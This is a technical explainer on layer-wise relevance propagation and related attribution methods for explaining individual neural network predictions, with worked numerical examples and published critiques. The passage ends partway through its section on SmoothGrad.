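# Layer-wise relevance propagation and other attribution methods for explaining single neural network predictions

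## What it means to explain a single prediction

An attribution gives each feature of an input a score for how much it contributed to one prediction of a trained model. The features are usually pixels in a photograph, and words or pieces of words in a text. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which computes these scores by passing a network's output score back through the layers until it reaches the input. The practical reason for using attribution methods is to check whether a model uses its input sensibly, which accuracy alone does not show. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) points out that high accuracy may instead come from an artefact in the data that happens to go with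 the right answer.

### A small network

One of the networks on which Bach and colleagues tried LRP is a simple one that sorts images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into the ten classes 0 to 9. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so the network receives 784 numbers, running from −1 for white paper to 1 for black ink. The network has three layers of 1,296 neurons each between the pixels and the ten outputs.

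A neuron is a short calculation. It multiplies every number that arrives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function g:

z_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j,  x_j = g(z_j)

Here x_i is the output of neuron i in the layer below, w_ij is the weight on the connection from i to j, and b_j is the bias. The result x_j is the activation of neuron j. In this network g is the rectifier, or ReLU, max(0, t), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases, and after a million training steps the network reached 99.2% accuracy.

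The top layer outputs ten raw scores, called logits, one per class. The softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum to turn the scores into probabilities. The gradient of a logit is a list of 784 slopes, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the logit changes as that pixel gets slightly darker. A single backward pass through the network, using the same procedure as in training, computes all 784 slopes.

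A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, splits its input into tokens, which are words or word pieces in text and can be square patches in images. In each layer, self-attention mixes information between tokens at any distance, using weights that the network computes anew for each input.

### Which parts of this input account for this score

Suppose the digit network gives an image its highest logit for the class "4". An attribution method is meant to determine which pixels account for that score, and by how much. Two related questions are easy to confuse with this one.

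Some explanations concern the model's behaviour in general, and others concern a single prediction. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) illustrated the difference in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* with a classic data set of 150 iris flowers, described by the length and width of their petals and sepals. They trained a classifier to separate one species, *versicolor*, from two others, and explained its output for each flower. *Setosa* flowers fell outside the *versicolor* class because their petals were smaller, and *virginica* flowers did because their petals were larger. A ranking of features over the whole data set would put petal size near the top but would not show that it works in opposite directions for the two species. Explanations based on human concepts, such as the importance of stripes for the class "zebra", also mostly describe the model's general behaviour.

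The other question is about how the world works. When Bach and colleagues applied their method to an older type of image classifier, blue sky seemed to count in favour of "aeroplane", while the tails of the planes consistently received negative scores. This may be an accurate description of the classifier, but it is absurd as a description of aeroplanes. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a long critique of the field, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues note that "explanation" there generally concerns how a model works and leaves open how the world works. Applied researchers slip from one to the other. Among the claims Sarpong and Commey found in published papers for *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), their survey of these methods, is that one feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". No standard attribution method supports such a claim without strong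 extra assumptions about how the data came about.

Whether an explanation should describe the model or the data depends on who needs it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts a loan applicant with a biologist. The applicant wants to know why the lender's model produced its score, even if the model is a poor one. The biologist uses a model only to find out which measurements are really related to the outcome. The paper compared two versions of one attribution method that treat absent features differently, and each version did better in one of the two cases.

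### Reading a heatmap, and choosing what it explains

A heatmap shows an attribution as colours over the input. Positive scores are usually red, negative scores blue and scores near zero a neutral colour, though colour scales vary and some methods discard the sign. If a method keeps the sign, a positive score means that the feature counted as evidence for the class in question, and a negative score means that it counted against that class.

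The evidence for a prediction can lie outside the object, so it is a mistake to judge a heatmap by how neatly it traces the object's outline. In the heatmaps of Bach and colleagues for a handwritten 4, the blank paper between the tops of the two upright strokes scores strongly positive, which they attribute to the absence of the stroke that would close a 9. When the same network's heatmap is computed for the class "9" instead, that blank area scores negative. In a handwritten 3, the middle stroke supports both "3" and "8", while the missing connections on the left support "3" and count against "8".

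Comparing the strength of colours between two heatmaps is also a mistake unless you know how each was scaled. Bach and colleagues usually divided all the scores in an image by the largest absolute score. The strongest pixel then appears in full colour even if the image gave the network almost no evidence for the class. Dividing by the largest absolute score across a set of images avoids this, but makes some heatmaps very pale.

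The example of the 4 and the 9 shows why one has to choose an output before computing an attribution. The digit network produces ten logits for each image, so each image has ten attributions. The common choice is the logit of the predicted class. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the logit to the probability when they generated artificial images to represent a class, because a probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall, and they wanted to isolate the class itself.

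That same isolation is a drawback for someone who wants to know why the model chose one class over another. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) reports LRP heatmaps for a photograph containing a zebra and an African elephant. The heatmaps for "zebra" and "African elephant" were practically the same, and each highlighted both animals. A contrastive version of LRP, designed to show what distinguishes one class from the others, separated the two animals.

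Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, found the same pattern with other methods, on photographs of birds where the network hesitated between species. Heatmaps computed from the logits of the two likeliest species differed mainly in intensity. They then started from the probability instead, which for most gradient-based methods amounts to taking the heatmap of one class and subtracting a weighted sum of the heatmaps of its rivals, with the strongest rivals weighted most. The two heatmaps became almost complementary. The authors also checked whether the new maps had picked out regions that matter to the choice. They kept only the regions with positive scores for the runner-up species and blurred the rest. On average the runner-up's share of the probability that the two species held between them went from 0.29 to 0.46 with heatmaps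 from the logit, and to 0.76 with the contrastive ones. (These figures are for Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarse heatmaps from a late layer of the network.)

The choice of what to explain matters even more in language models, because the model picks the next token out of tens of thousands. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". An attribution of the score for "barking" tends to single out the last token, "from". This is reasonable, because "from" rules out every verb form without "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to "crying". An attribution of the difference between those two scores highlights "dog", and an attribution of the difference between "barking" and "walking" highlights "stop". These three attributions don't contradict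 each other, because each explains a different quantity. For the same reason, Sarpong and Commey advise that when two methods disagree, one should first check that both were explaining the same output.

### Why a linear model is easy and a deep one is not

Take a model with two inputs and nothing in between:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the weights are 2 and −1 and the inputs are 3 and 4, so y = 6 − 4 = 2. The obvious attribution multiplies each input by its weight, which gives 6 for the first input and −4 for the second. These products add up to the prediction, and their signs show which input raised the output and which lowered it. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) defends the product with the intuition that a feature should count as relevant only if it is present and the classifier reacts to it. If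 the model has a bias, one can report it separately or divide it evenly among the inputs, as Bach and colleagues do in their linear example.

Even for this linear model, the weights alone are a rival answer. Simonyan and colleagues started from the same model and took the size of each weight as the importance of its pixel. The two answers serve different purposes. The weight, 2, is how much y rises when x₁ rises by one unit, while the product, 6, is what x₁ contributes compared with an input of zero. Sarpong and Commey's list of errors also includes reading a contribution as the effect of a one-unit change. An objection from neuroimaging applies to both answers, since a large weight may serve only to cancel noise in another input.

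Without the function g, any stack of layers collapses into one linear formula with one overall weight per input, so the products would remain valid however deep the network was. The rectifier prevents this collapse, as a small network from Montavon and colleagues shows. The network computes the larger of two positive inputs. Its three hidden neurons calculate max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁) and max(0, x₁ + x₂), and the output is half their sum.

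x₁ has no single weight in this network. It enters the three neurons with weights 1, −1 and 1, and whether the first two are active also depends on x₂. At the input (3, 2.9), the first and third neurons are active, and the network reduces to y = x₁. The gradient is (1, 0), and multiplying it by the input gives the attribution (3, 0). At (2.9, 3), the second neuron is active instead of the first, the network reduces to y = x₂, and the attribution is (0, 3). The output is 3 in both cases, but changing each input by 0.1 moves all of the attribution from x₁ to x₂.

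In both attributions, the credits add up exactly to the output. Montavon and colleagues show that this always holds for the products of gradient and input in a ReLU network without biases, so a correct sum doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. The credit of 3 for x₁ also doesn't match the effect of removing x₁, since setting it to zero at the first point lowers the output only from 3 to 2.9.

Sometimes the correct way to divide an output among the inputs depends on the starting point, called the baseline. Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1 and setting either input to zero makes it 0. With a baseline of (0, 0), an even split seems natural. With a baseline of (1, 0), only x₂ has changed, so it gets all the credit. Each attribution is correct for its own baseline. Inputs can also interact in the digit network, which is small but contains 3,888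 rectifiers. Those in the second and third layers switch on or off depending on the outputs of the layers below.

### From gradients to decomposition

A network has no fixed weight for each input, so the early methods used the local weight, the gradient. Baehrens and colleagues proposed this in 2009 for classifiers of any type. At the time, they wrote, decision trees were the only classifiers that came with explanations of individual cases. They had drug discovery in mind, where chemists modify a promising compound step by step and want to know which change would make it less toxic. A list of slopes comes close to providing that information. Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to large image networks in 2013. Their saliency map assigns each pixel the absolute value of its steepest slope across the three colour channels, so it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against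 it. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, also from 2013, took a more direct approach by covering up one part of an image after another to see how the classifier's output changed.

Bach and colleagues objected in 2015 that a function's slope at a point has no direct relationship to its value there. Montavon and colleagues later used cars as an example: the gradient shows what would make an image more or less of a car, but the explanation should show what makes it a car. Samek and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a scooter. The gradient is large over parts of the empty street because something resembling a motorbike there would raise the score, while the LRP heatmap highlights the scooter.

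What Bach and colleagues wanted instead was a decomposition, a set of scores R_d, one for each pixel d, whose sum is at least approximately the output itself:

f(x) ≈ Σ_d R_d

The requirement that the scores add up to the output is too weak to determine them. In the linear example above, where the products were 6 and −4, dividing the output of 2 in proportion to the absolute size of the products gives scores of 1.2 and 0.8. These add up to 2, but the second score is positive even though the second input lowered the output.

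## How layer-wise relevance propagation shares out a prediction

LRP narrows the choice by making the scores add up in every layer of the network, not just at the pixels. Bach and colleagues define it through constraints on how relevance moves. The output neuron starts with relevance equal to the score f(x). Each neuron k then splits its relevance R_k into messages R_i←k, one for every neuron i that feeds it, and these messages must add up to what the neuron had:

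Σ_i R_i←k = R_k

The relevance of a neuron further down is the sum of the messages that reach it from above:

R_i = Σ_k R_i←k

Together, the two equations guarantee conservation, meaning that relevance sums to f(x) in every layer from the top down to the pixels. Bach and colleagues point out that this definition is not an algorithm. Any formula for the messages that satisfies the equations counts as LRP, and different formulas can produce different heatmaps from the same network and image.

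A method can conserve relevance and still give an answer that makes no sense. Bach and colleagues' counterexample is the division by absolute size that gave 1.2 and 0.8 in the linear example, which gives every input the sign of f(x). Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, give two cruder cases. One spreads f(x) evenly over all the pixels of every image, and the other assigns all of it to the first pixel. Both conserve relevance and, when the score is positive, produce no negative values, so they meet the paper's two formal requirements. The paper concludes that nobody can write down every property a meaningful heatmap should have, so the remaining properties have to come from the choice of algorithm.

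### The basic rule

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ + 2h₂

At the input x = (2, 1), the hidden neurons have activations h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, and the output is y = 5.

When the network makes its prediction, neuron i adds the amount a_i w_ik to the sum inside neuron k, where a_i is its activation and w_ik the weight between them. The basic rule, also known as LRP-0, sends relevance back in the same proportions:

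R_i←k = (a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk) · R_k

The output has relevance 5. h₁ contributed 3 to its sum and h₂ contributed 2, so these are their relevances. The sum inside h₁ was 2 from x₁ plus 1 from x₂, so h₁ sends 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The sum inside h₂ was 2 − 1 = 1, so the share of x₁ is 2/1 and the share of x₂ is −1/1. Since h₂ has relevance 2, it sends 4 to x₁ and −2 to x₂. Adding the messages each input receives gives the attribution (6, −1), which sums to 5.

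The negative score for x₂ agrees with the effect of removing x₂. Setting it to zero lowers h₁ to 2 but raises h₂ to 2, and the output goes up from 5 to 6. The score of 6 for x₁ doesn't match the effect of setting x₁ to zero, which lowers the output by only 4.

The rectifier doesn't appear in the rule. Bach and colleagues note that the nonlinear function affects how much relevance a neuron has, but not how the neuron divides it, so the rule also works with functions that have no usable gradient. The rule has a weakness, which can be seen at h₂, where a neuron with 2 units of relevance sent out 4 and −2. These opposing messages grow without limit as the contributions to a neuron come closer to cancelling.

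### Why the basic rule is gradient times input

In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives exactly the product of gradient and input. To see why, suppose that in some layer the relevance of every neuron equals its activation times the slope of the output with respect to that activation:

R_k = a_k · ∂y/∂a_k

This holds at the output, where the relevance is y and the slope is 1. The activation of an active neuron without a bias is simply the sum Σ_h a_h w_hk, which is also the denominator in the basic rule. The two cancel, and for the layer below

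R_i = Σ_k (a_i w_ik / a_k) · a_k · ∂y/∂a_k = a_i · Σ_k w_ik · ∂y/∂a_k = a_i · ∂y/∂a_i

where the sums run over the active neurons and the last step is the chain rule. Inactive neurons drop out because they have no relevance and pass on no gradient. The relation therefore carries down from layer to layer until it reaches the input. In the worked network both hidden neurons are active, so y = (x₁ + x₂) + 2(x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁ − x₂. The gradient is (3, −1), and multiplying it by the input (2, 1) gives (6, −1) again.

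*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) traces this result to a 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, published a year after LRP appeared. The result is awkward for the original case for LRP, which rested partly on the shortcomings of gradients, because for a ReLU network under the basic rule, LRP adds nothing to a method that takes one line of code. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) shows that the equivalence extends to networks with max-pooling, where a neuron copies the largest of its inputs, but fails for ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image network whose hidden values can be positive or negative.

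The basic rule inherits the gradient's instability. In deep networks, the gradient can change erratically between neighbouring inputs while the output barely changes, which is called gradient shattering. A small-scale example is the network that computes the larger of two inputs, where the whole attribution jumped from one input to the other. Gibaru and Nyiri measured the effect on VGG-16, a standard image network with 16 layers of weights. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the basic rule's heatmap by 1.5%, compared with 0.06 to 0.11% for the other rules they tried.

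### What biases and the epsilon rule absorb

The epsilon rule prevents the very large messages by adding a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum z_k already there:

R_i←k = (a_i w_ik / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k))) · R_k

The shares no longer add up to one, so some relevance disappears at each neuron. According to *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026), the lost fraction is exactly

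ε / (|z_k| + ε)

as long as the neuron has no bias. With ε = 0.1 in the worked network, the output neuron loses 2% of its relevance, h₁ loses 3% and h₂, whose sum is only 1, loses 9%. The input scores become 5.46 and −0.83. They sum to 4.63, so the stabiliser has absorbed 0.37 of the output.

The loss is partly intentional. Neurons with weak or contradictory inputs lose the most relevance, which makes the heatmap sparser and less noisy. If ε is very large, though, almost no relevance reaches the input. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, used ε = 0.001 for the part of a network that reads questions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used 0.1, which it describes as relatively large, and reports scores that still resemble gradient times input.

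Biases also receive relevance. Suppose h₂ had a bias of 1. Its activation would be 2 and the output 7. Its relevance would be 4, of which x₁ would receive (2/2) · 4 = 4, x₂ would receive (−1/2) · 4 = −2, and the bias would receive the remaining 2. The total input scores would still be 6 and −1, which sum to 5, but the output would now be 7. A negative bias makes the input scores sum to more than the output. With a bias of −0.5, for example, the scores are unchanged but the output is 4.

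Bach and colleagues show that, in general, the fraction of a neuron's relevance that reaches its inputs under the basic rule is 1 − b_k/z_k, where z_k includes the bias b_k. Leaving the bias's share at the neuron creates a gap between the heatmap's total and the score, while distributing it over the inputs credits pixels with something that doesn't depend on them. Descriptions of LRP as conserving relevance usually don't mention this gap. *Playing the network backward* (2026) states that relevance is conserved except for what biases and stabilisers absorb.

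### Rules that favour positive contributions

Bach and colleagues also proposed a stabilising method that needs no ε. The alpha-beta rule divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions to a neuron, so that the two can no longer cancel in the denominator:

R_i←k = (α · (a_i w_ik)⁺ / Σ_h (a_h w_hk)⁺ − β · (a_i w_ik)⁻ / Σ_h (a_h w_hk)⁻) · R_k

The signs ⁺ and ⁻ mean that only the positive or only the negative contributions count. Conservation requires α − β = 1. Equivalently, the original paper adds the two terms and requires α + β = 1. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) notes that with other values, every layer multiplies the total by a constant.

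In their 2016 summary, Samek and colleagues report that α = 2 and β = 1 produced sharp, attractive heatmaps. But the formula needs care when a neuron receives no negative contributions. In the worked network, h₁ receives none, so its second term is zero divided by zero. Leaving that term out would make h₁ pass on 6 units of relevance when it had only 3.

With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions receive relevance. Activations in a ReLU network are never negative, so the rule ignores every negative weight. It is often called the z⁺ rule or the positive-weights rule. In the worked network, h₁ still sends 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, but h₂ now sends both of its units to x₁, so the attribution is (4, 1).

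The gamma rule, a later addition, lies between this and the basic rule. It replaces each weight w by w + γw⁺, which makes positive weights larger by the factor 1 + γ and leaves negative ones alone:

R_i←k = (a_i (w_ik + γ w_ik⁺) / Σ_h a_h (w_hk + γ w_hk⁺)) · R_k

With γ = 0 this is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the positive-weights rule. With γ = 1 the contributions to h₂ are 4 and −1 instead of 2 and −1, so h₂ sends (4/3) · 2 = 2.67 to x₁ and −0.67 to x₂. Adding the relevance from h₁ gives totals of 4.67 for x₁ and 0.33 for x₂.

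The attributions (6, −1), (4.67, 0.33) and (4, 1) all sum to 5, so conservation gives no reason to prefer one. But x₂ counts against the output in the first and for it in the other two. Its score passes through zero at γ = 0.5. Under the basic rule, the −2 that x₂ receives for lowering h₂ outweighs the 1 it receives for raising h₁. Under the positive-weights rule, the effect of x₂ on h₂ appears only as lower relevance for h₂, which reduces the score of x₁. This rule cannot produce a negative score in a ReLU network with non-negative inputs and a positive output, so a user who reads its heatmap as showing evidence for and against a class would draw the wrong conclusion about x₂.

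Some LRP rules can also credit an input that has no influence, a known failing listed by Sarpong and Commey. If the output of the worked network were h₁ + h₂, it would equal 2x₁ for all inputs near (2, 1), so x₂ would have no effect there. The basic rule correctly gives x₂ zero relevance, with scores of (4, 0), but the positive-weights rule gives (3, 1).

In exchange, the positive-weights rule gives scores that change much less when the input changes slightly. For the network that computes the larger of two inputs, it gives the attribution (1.55, 1.45) at (3, 2.9) and (1.45, 1.55) at (2.9, 3). Gibaru and Nyiri prove that this steadiness holds in general where a single rectifier switches on or off, but scores can still jump under any of the rules where a max-pooling neuron changes which input it copies.

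### The first layer and other special cases

Both the gamma rule and the alpha-beta rule assume that a layer's inputs are not negative. Pixels often are. In the digit network of the previous section, white paper had the value −1. The basic rule has a related problem, since a pixel with the value zero always gets a score of zero, whatever shade zero happens to stand for. Montavon, Bach and colleagues therefore derived a rule for the first layer that uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can take, l and h:

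R_i←k = ((x_i w_ik − l_i w_ik⁺ − h_i w_ik⁻) / Σ_j (x_j w_jk − l_j w_jk⁺ − h_j w_jk⁻)) · R_k

This pixel-range rule, or zᴮ rule, measures each pixel from the value that would contribute least to neuron k, which is the lowest possible value if the weight is positive and the highest if it is negative. No term in the formula can then be negative. For inputs with no fixed range, the same paper proposed the w² rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. A third option for the lowest layers, the flat rule, gives each input of a neuron an equal share to make the heatmap deliberately coarser.

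The table lists each rule's results for the worked network and where Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend or describe using it. For the first-layer rules, the basic rule passes relevance from the output to h₁ and h₂.

| Rule | Usual place | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Very top layers | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | Fully connected layers near the output | 5.46 | −0.83 | 4.63 |
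| Gamma, γ = 1 | Convolutional layers | 4.67 | 0.33 | 5 |
| Positive weights (α = 1, β = 0) | Convolutional layers | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Pixel range, inputs from 0 to 2 | First layer, pixels | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5 |
| w² | First layer, unlimited inputs | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Flat | Lowest layers, for a coarser map | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

In this example, the w² and flat rules give the even split used above as an example of a meaningless answer, partly because all first-layer weights are 1 or −1. In a large network, these rules split relevance evenly or nearly evenly only within the small patch of pixels that each first-layer neuron covers, and the relevance of those neurons still depends on the image.

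Some layers need no new rule. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights, and max-pooling passes all the relevance to the largest input. After training, batch normalisation rescales activations using fixed statistics, so practitioners usually merge it into the neighbouring layer before propagating relevance. Multiplication is harder to handle. In an LSTM, a type of network for sequences, a signal is multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much of it passes. Samek, Arras and colleagues report that on standard LSTMs, giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate clearly outperformed an equal or a proportional split. Transformers also multiply activations, and attention and layer normalisation break conservation unless they have their own rules.

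### Mixing rules by depth

Early applications of LRP used one rule throughout a network. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) describe how researchers gradually moved to combinations of rules that they judged better by eye, and measure whether these were better. The usual combination, which they call a composite, is for convolutional image networks. These networks start with many convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes input from a small patch of the layer below, and end with a few fully connected layers. The composite uses the basic or epsilon rule in the fully connected layers, the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, and often the flat or pixel-range rule at the input.

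Each rule in the composite avoids a failure of the others. The basic rule keeps the negative evidence that distinguishes one class from another, but over many layers, gradient shattering makes its heatmaps noisy. The alpha-beta rule is robust against shattering, but near the output it tends to assign relevance to whatever activates the network, regardless of the class being explained. Kohlbrenner and colleagues illustrate both failures with a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat. The composite distinguished the two classes well, but no single rule did. The alpha-beta rule also assumes a positive output score, and if the chosen logit is negative, the sign of every score in the heatmap can flip.

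The measurement used photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. The score was the fraction of positive relevance that fell inside the box, multiplied by the ratio of image size to box size so that small objects counted for more. Spreading relevance evenly over the image gives a score of 1. On Pascal VOC, a collection whose images often contain several kinds of object, the best composite scored 2.72, the basic rule 2.13 and the positive-weights rule 1.49. On ImageNet, with a deeper network and one labelled class per image, the scores were 1.90, 1.35 and 1.61. Of the two uniform rules, the basic rule scored higher on Pascal VOC and the positive-weights rule scored higher on ImageNet. This fits the explanation that the basic rule does worse in deeper networks and the positive-weights rule does worse when a picture contains several objects.

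These numbers measure how well a heatmap locates the object, but the network may have relied on something else. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested this by covering either the object or its surroundings with the average colour. Covering the object lowered the class score more, especially for small objects. This supports the comparison on average but does not show that any single heatmap is accurate.

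The composite keeps some weaknesses of the rules it combines. Sixt and Landgraf argue that the positive-weights rule produces an almost fixed pattern across the convolutional layers, and that the rule used in the layers above can only make regions of this pattern stronger or weaker. If the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, the class-specific part of the explanation would be an 8 × 8 grid of values that scale the pattern, and the fine detail would come from the pattern itself. Tests that randomise a network's weights expose the same problem.

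The same combination of rules does not suit every model. Samek, Arras and colleagues mention that the epsilon rule worked well on a text-classification network. For a model that answers questions about images, they used the positive-weights rule throughout the image-processing part because it had outperformed a composite in an earlier test. They suggest the positive-weights rule as a starting point for any new ReLU network, largely because it has no settings to adjust. They recommend trying several combinations and keeping the best when there is an objective measure of quality. This is quick because each heatmap takes about as much computation as one backward pass, and a graphics processor can compute hundreds per second.

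### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon, Bach and colleagues wanted a reason for choosing one rule over another. They acknowledged that the choice so far had been mainly heuristic. Their starting point was the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a straight-line function. If x̃ is a point where the score is zero, called a root point, then

f(x) ≈ Σ_p (∂f/∂x_p at x̃) · (x_p − x̃_p)

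and each term of the sum can serve as the score of one pixel. For a photograph of a building, a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred out and everything else unchanged. The difference x − x̃ is then an image of the building alone. The root point acts as the baseline.

Applying the method to a whole network requires a slow search for the nearest root, and the search may fail. Bach and colleagues had already noted that it can end at an image that a person can't tell apart from the original, so the difference between the two explains nothing. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by expanding one neuron at a time.

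It first assumes that the relevance of a neuron is its activation multiplied by a factor that stays roughly constant, R_k ≈ a_k c_k. The activation is a rectified sum of the neuron's inputs, so on the active side of the rectifier the relevance is a straight-line function of those inputs and the Taylor expansion has no error. After choosing a root ã, a point where the sum inside the neuron reaches zero, one gets the message to each input directly:

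R_i←k = (a_i − ã_i) · w_ik · c_k

In the worked network, h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) has activation 1 and relevance 2, so c = 2. Its roots are the points (s, s), where x₁ and x₂ are equal. The messages from h₂ are 2(2 − s) = 4 − 2s for x₁ and −2(1 − s) = 2s − 2 for x₂, and they sum to 2 for every s. Setting s = 0 gives the basic rule's messages, 4 and −2. The gamma rule with γ = 1 corresponds to s = 2/3, the positive-weights rule to s = 1, the pixel-range rule to s = 4/3 and the w² rule to s = 3/2. As s rises from 0 to 3/2, the message to x₂ rises from −2 to 1.

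This gives the rules a common meaning, because each compares a layer's input with a reference input, called the root. The score of x₂ is negative if its value of 1 is compared with 0, and positive if it is compared with 1.5, because lowering x₂ raises h₂. This also suggests choosing a rule whose root is a possible input for the layer and close to the actual one. Montavon, Bach and colleagues derived the positive-weights rule for layers that receive non-negative activations, the pixel-range rule for pixels and the w² rule for inputs that can take any value. Samek, Arras and colleagues explain that the basic rule is noisy because its root, the origin, is far from the data, whereas the roots of the epsilon and gamma rules are closer. The alpha-beta rule can be justified in this way only for α = 1 and β = 0, which excludes the settings that produced the sharp heatmaps.

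To test deep Taylor decomposition, Montavon, Bach and colleagues trained a network to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. A Taylor expansion of the whole network at a nearby root lost much of the relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition conserved all of it and placed most of it on the correct digit. The rules guarantee conservation, so only the placement is evidence that the method finds the right pixels.

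### The objection that the root is a free choice

All five roots in the h₂ example have non-negative coordinates, so requiring the root to be a possible activation excludes none of them. Choosing the nearest root would single one out, but it leads to the w² rule, which in this network ignores the input values. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that there is no principled way to pick roots or rules. They contrast this with Shapley values, a method from game theory that follows uniquely from four stated requirements.

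Sixt and Landgraf's mathematical objection concerns expanding one layer at a time. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions, and a first-order Taylor expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same region as the input. They prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge these regions. If the root stays fixed while the input moves slightly, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to a method close to gradient times input, which it was meant to improve on. If the root moves with the input, as it does for the positive-weights rule, the scores of the layer below depend on how fast it moves. The theory sets no limit on that rate, so a suitable choice of roots could justify any explanation.

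They also checked whether the roots behind the usual rules lie in the same region as the input, as the theory requires. If they do, the network's gradient must be the same at both points. The test compared these gradients for 1,000 random inputs to an untrained network with three layers of ten neurons. For the gamma rule with γ = 1, the gradients were equal for 38.7% of the roots, and none of the four rules tested reached the required 100%. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output at the gamma rule's root was the same as at the input, so the root could not explain the output. A small random network can't show how often these failures happen in practice, but one counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee, and larger networks have many more regions where a root could lie.

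Defenders of the theory can reply that it is only meant to be approximate. Samek, Arras and colleagues argue that treating the factor c_k as constant is reasonable because it depends on the activations through two nested sums, which dilute the influence of each activation. This argument makes the approximation plausible, but it does not bound the error or resolve how to choose the root.

Gibaru and Nyiri offer a different foundation that needs no root points. They treat relevance as a flow from the output to the input and look for the flow that conserves relevance while deviating least from a given reference. They measure the deviation with relative entropy, a standard way to quantify how much one distribution differs from another. The solution is unique once the reference is fixed. Using only the positive contributions as the reference gives the positive-weights rule, and using all contributions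 with their signs gives the basic rule. Conservation becomes a constraint in a well-defined problem, but someone still has to choose the reference. In the worked network, that choice again determines whether x₂ scores 1 or −1.

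## Other definitions of a feature's contribution

LRP compares each neuron's inputs with a reference of their own, and the choice of rule fixes that reference without anyone having to name it. Most other attribution methods make a single comparison for the whole network. They differ in what they compare, and two small functions are enough to separate most of them:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at (2, 3), where the output is 6

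g(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where the output is 1

In the first function, each input matters only because the other one is present. The second rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses it to show how gradients can fail. The outputs of large networks flatten in the same way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) follows the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, as a baseline image gradually turns into a photograph. The score for the correct class rises early and then barely changes.

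The table gives each method's scores for the two functions, with zero as the baseline wherever a method needs one.

| Method | What it measures | x₁x₂ at (2, 3) | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope at the input | (3, 2) | 0 | One backward pass |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 1 | Average slope near the input | (3, 2) | 0.16 | One backward pass per noisy copy |
| Gradient times input | Slope scaled by the input | (6, 6) | 0 | One backward pass |
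| Integrated gradients | Change along a path from the baseline | (3, 3) | 1 | Usually 20 to 300 backward passes |
| DeepLIFT | Difference from reference activations | (6, 6) | 1 | One backward pass and an extra forward pass |
| Occlusion | Effect of removal | (6, 6) | 1 | One forward pass per feature or patch |
| Shapley values | Average effect of adding the feature | (3, 3) | 1 | Up to 2^d evaluations for d features |

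### Slopes near the input

The gradients in the table are correct as slopes. At (2, 3), a tiny increase in x₁ raises the product by three times that amount, and a tiny change in x at 2 doesn't change the second function's output. But setting x to zero would lower that output from 1 to 0, so a score of zero is misleading if someone reads it as the contribution of x. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because 2 × 0 is still 0. For the product, this method gives (6, 6), which adds up to twice the output. Neither function is a ReLU network without biases, so these scores aren't guaranteed to sum to the output.

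SmoothGrad deals with a different weakness, the erratic changes of the gradient between neighbouring inputs. It adds random noise ε to the input many times and averages the gradients:

S_i = average over ε of ∂f/∂x_i (x + ε)

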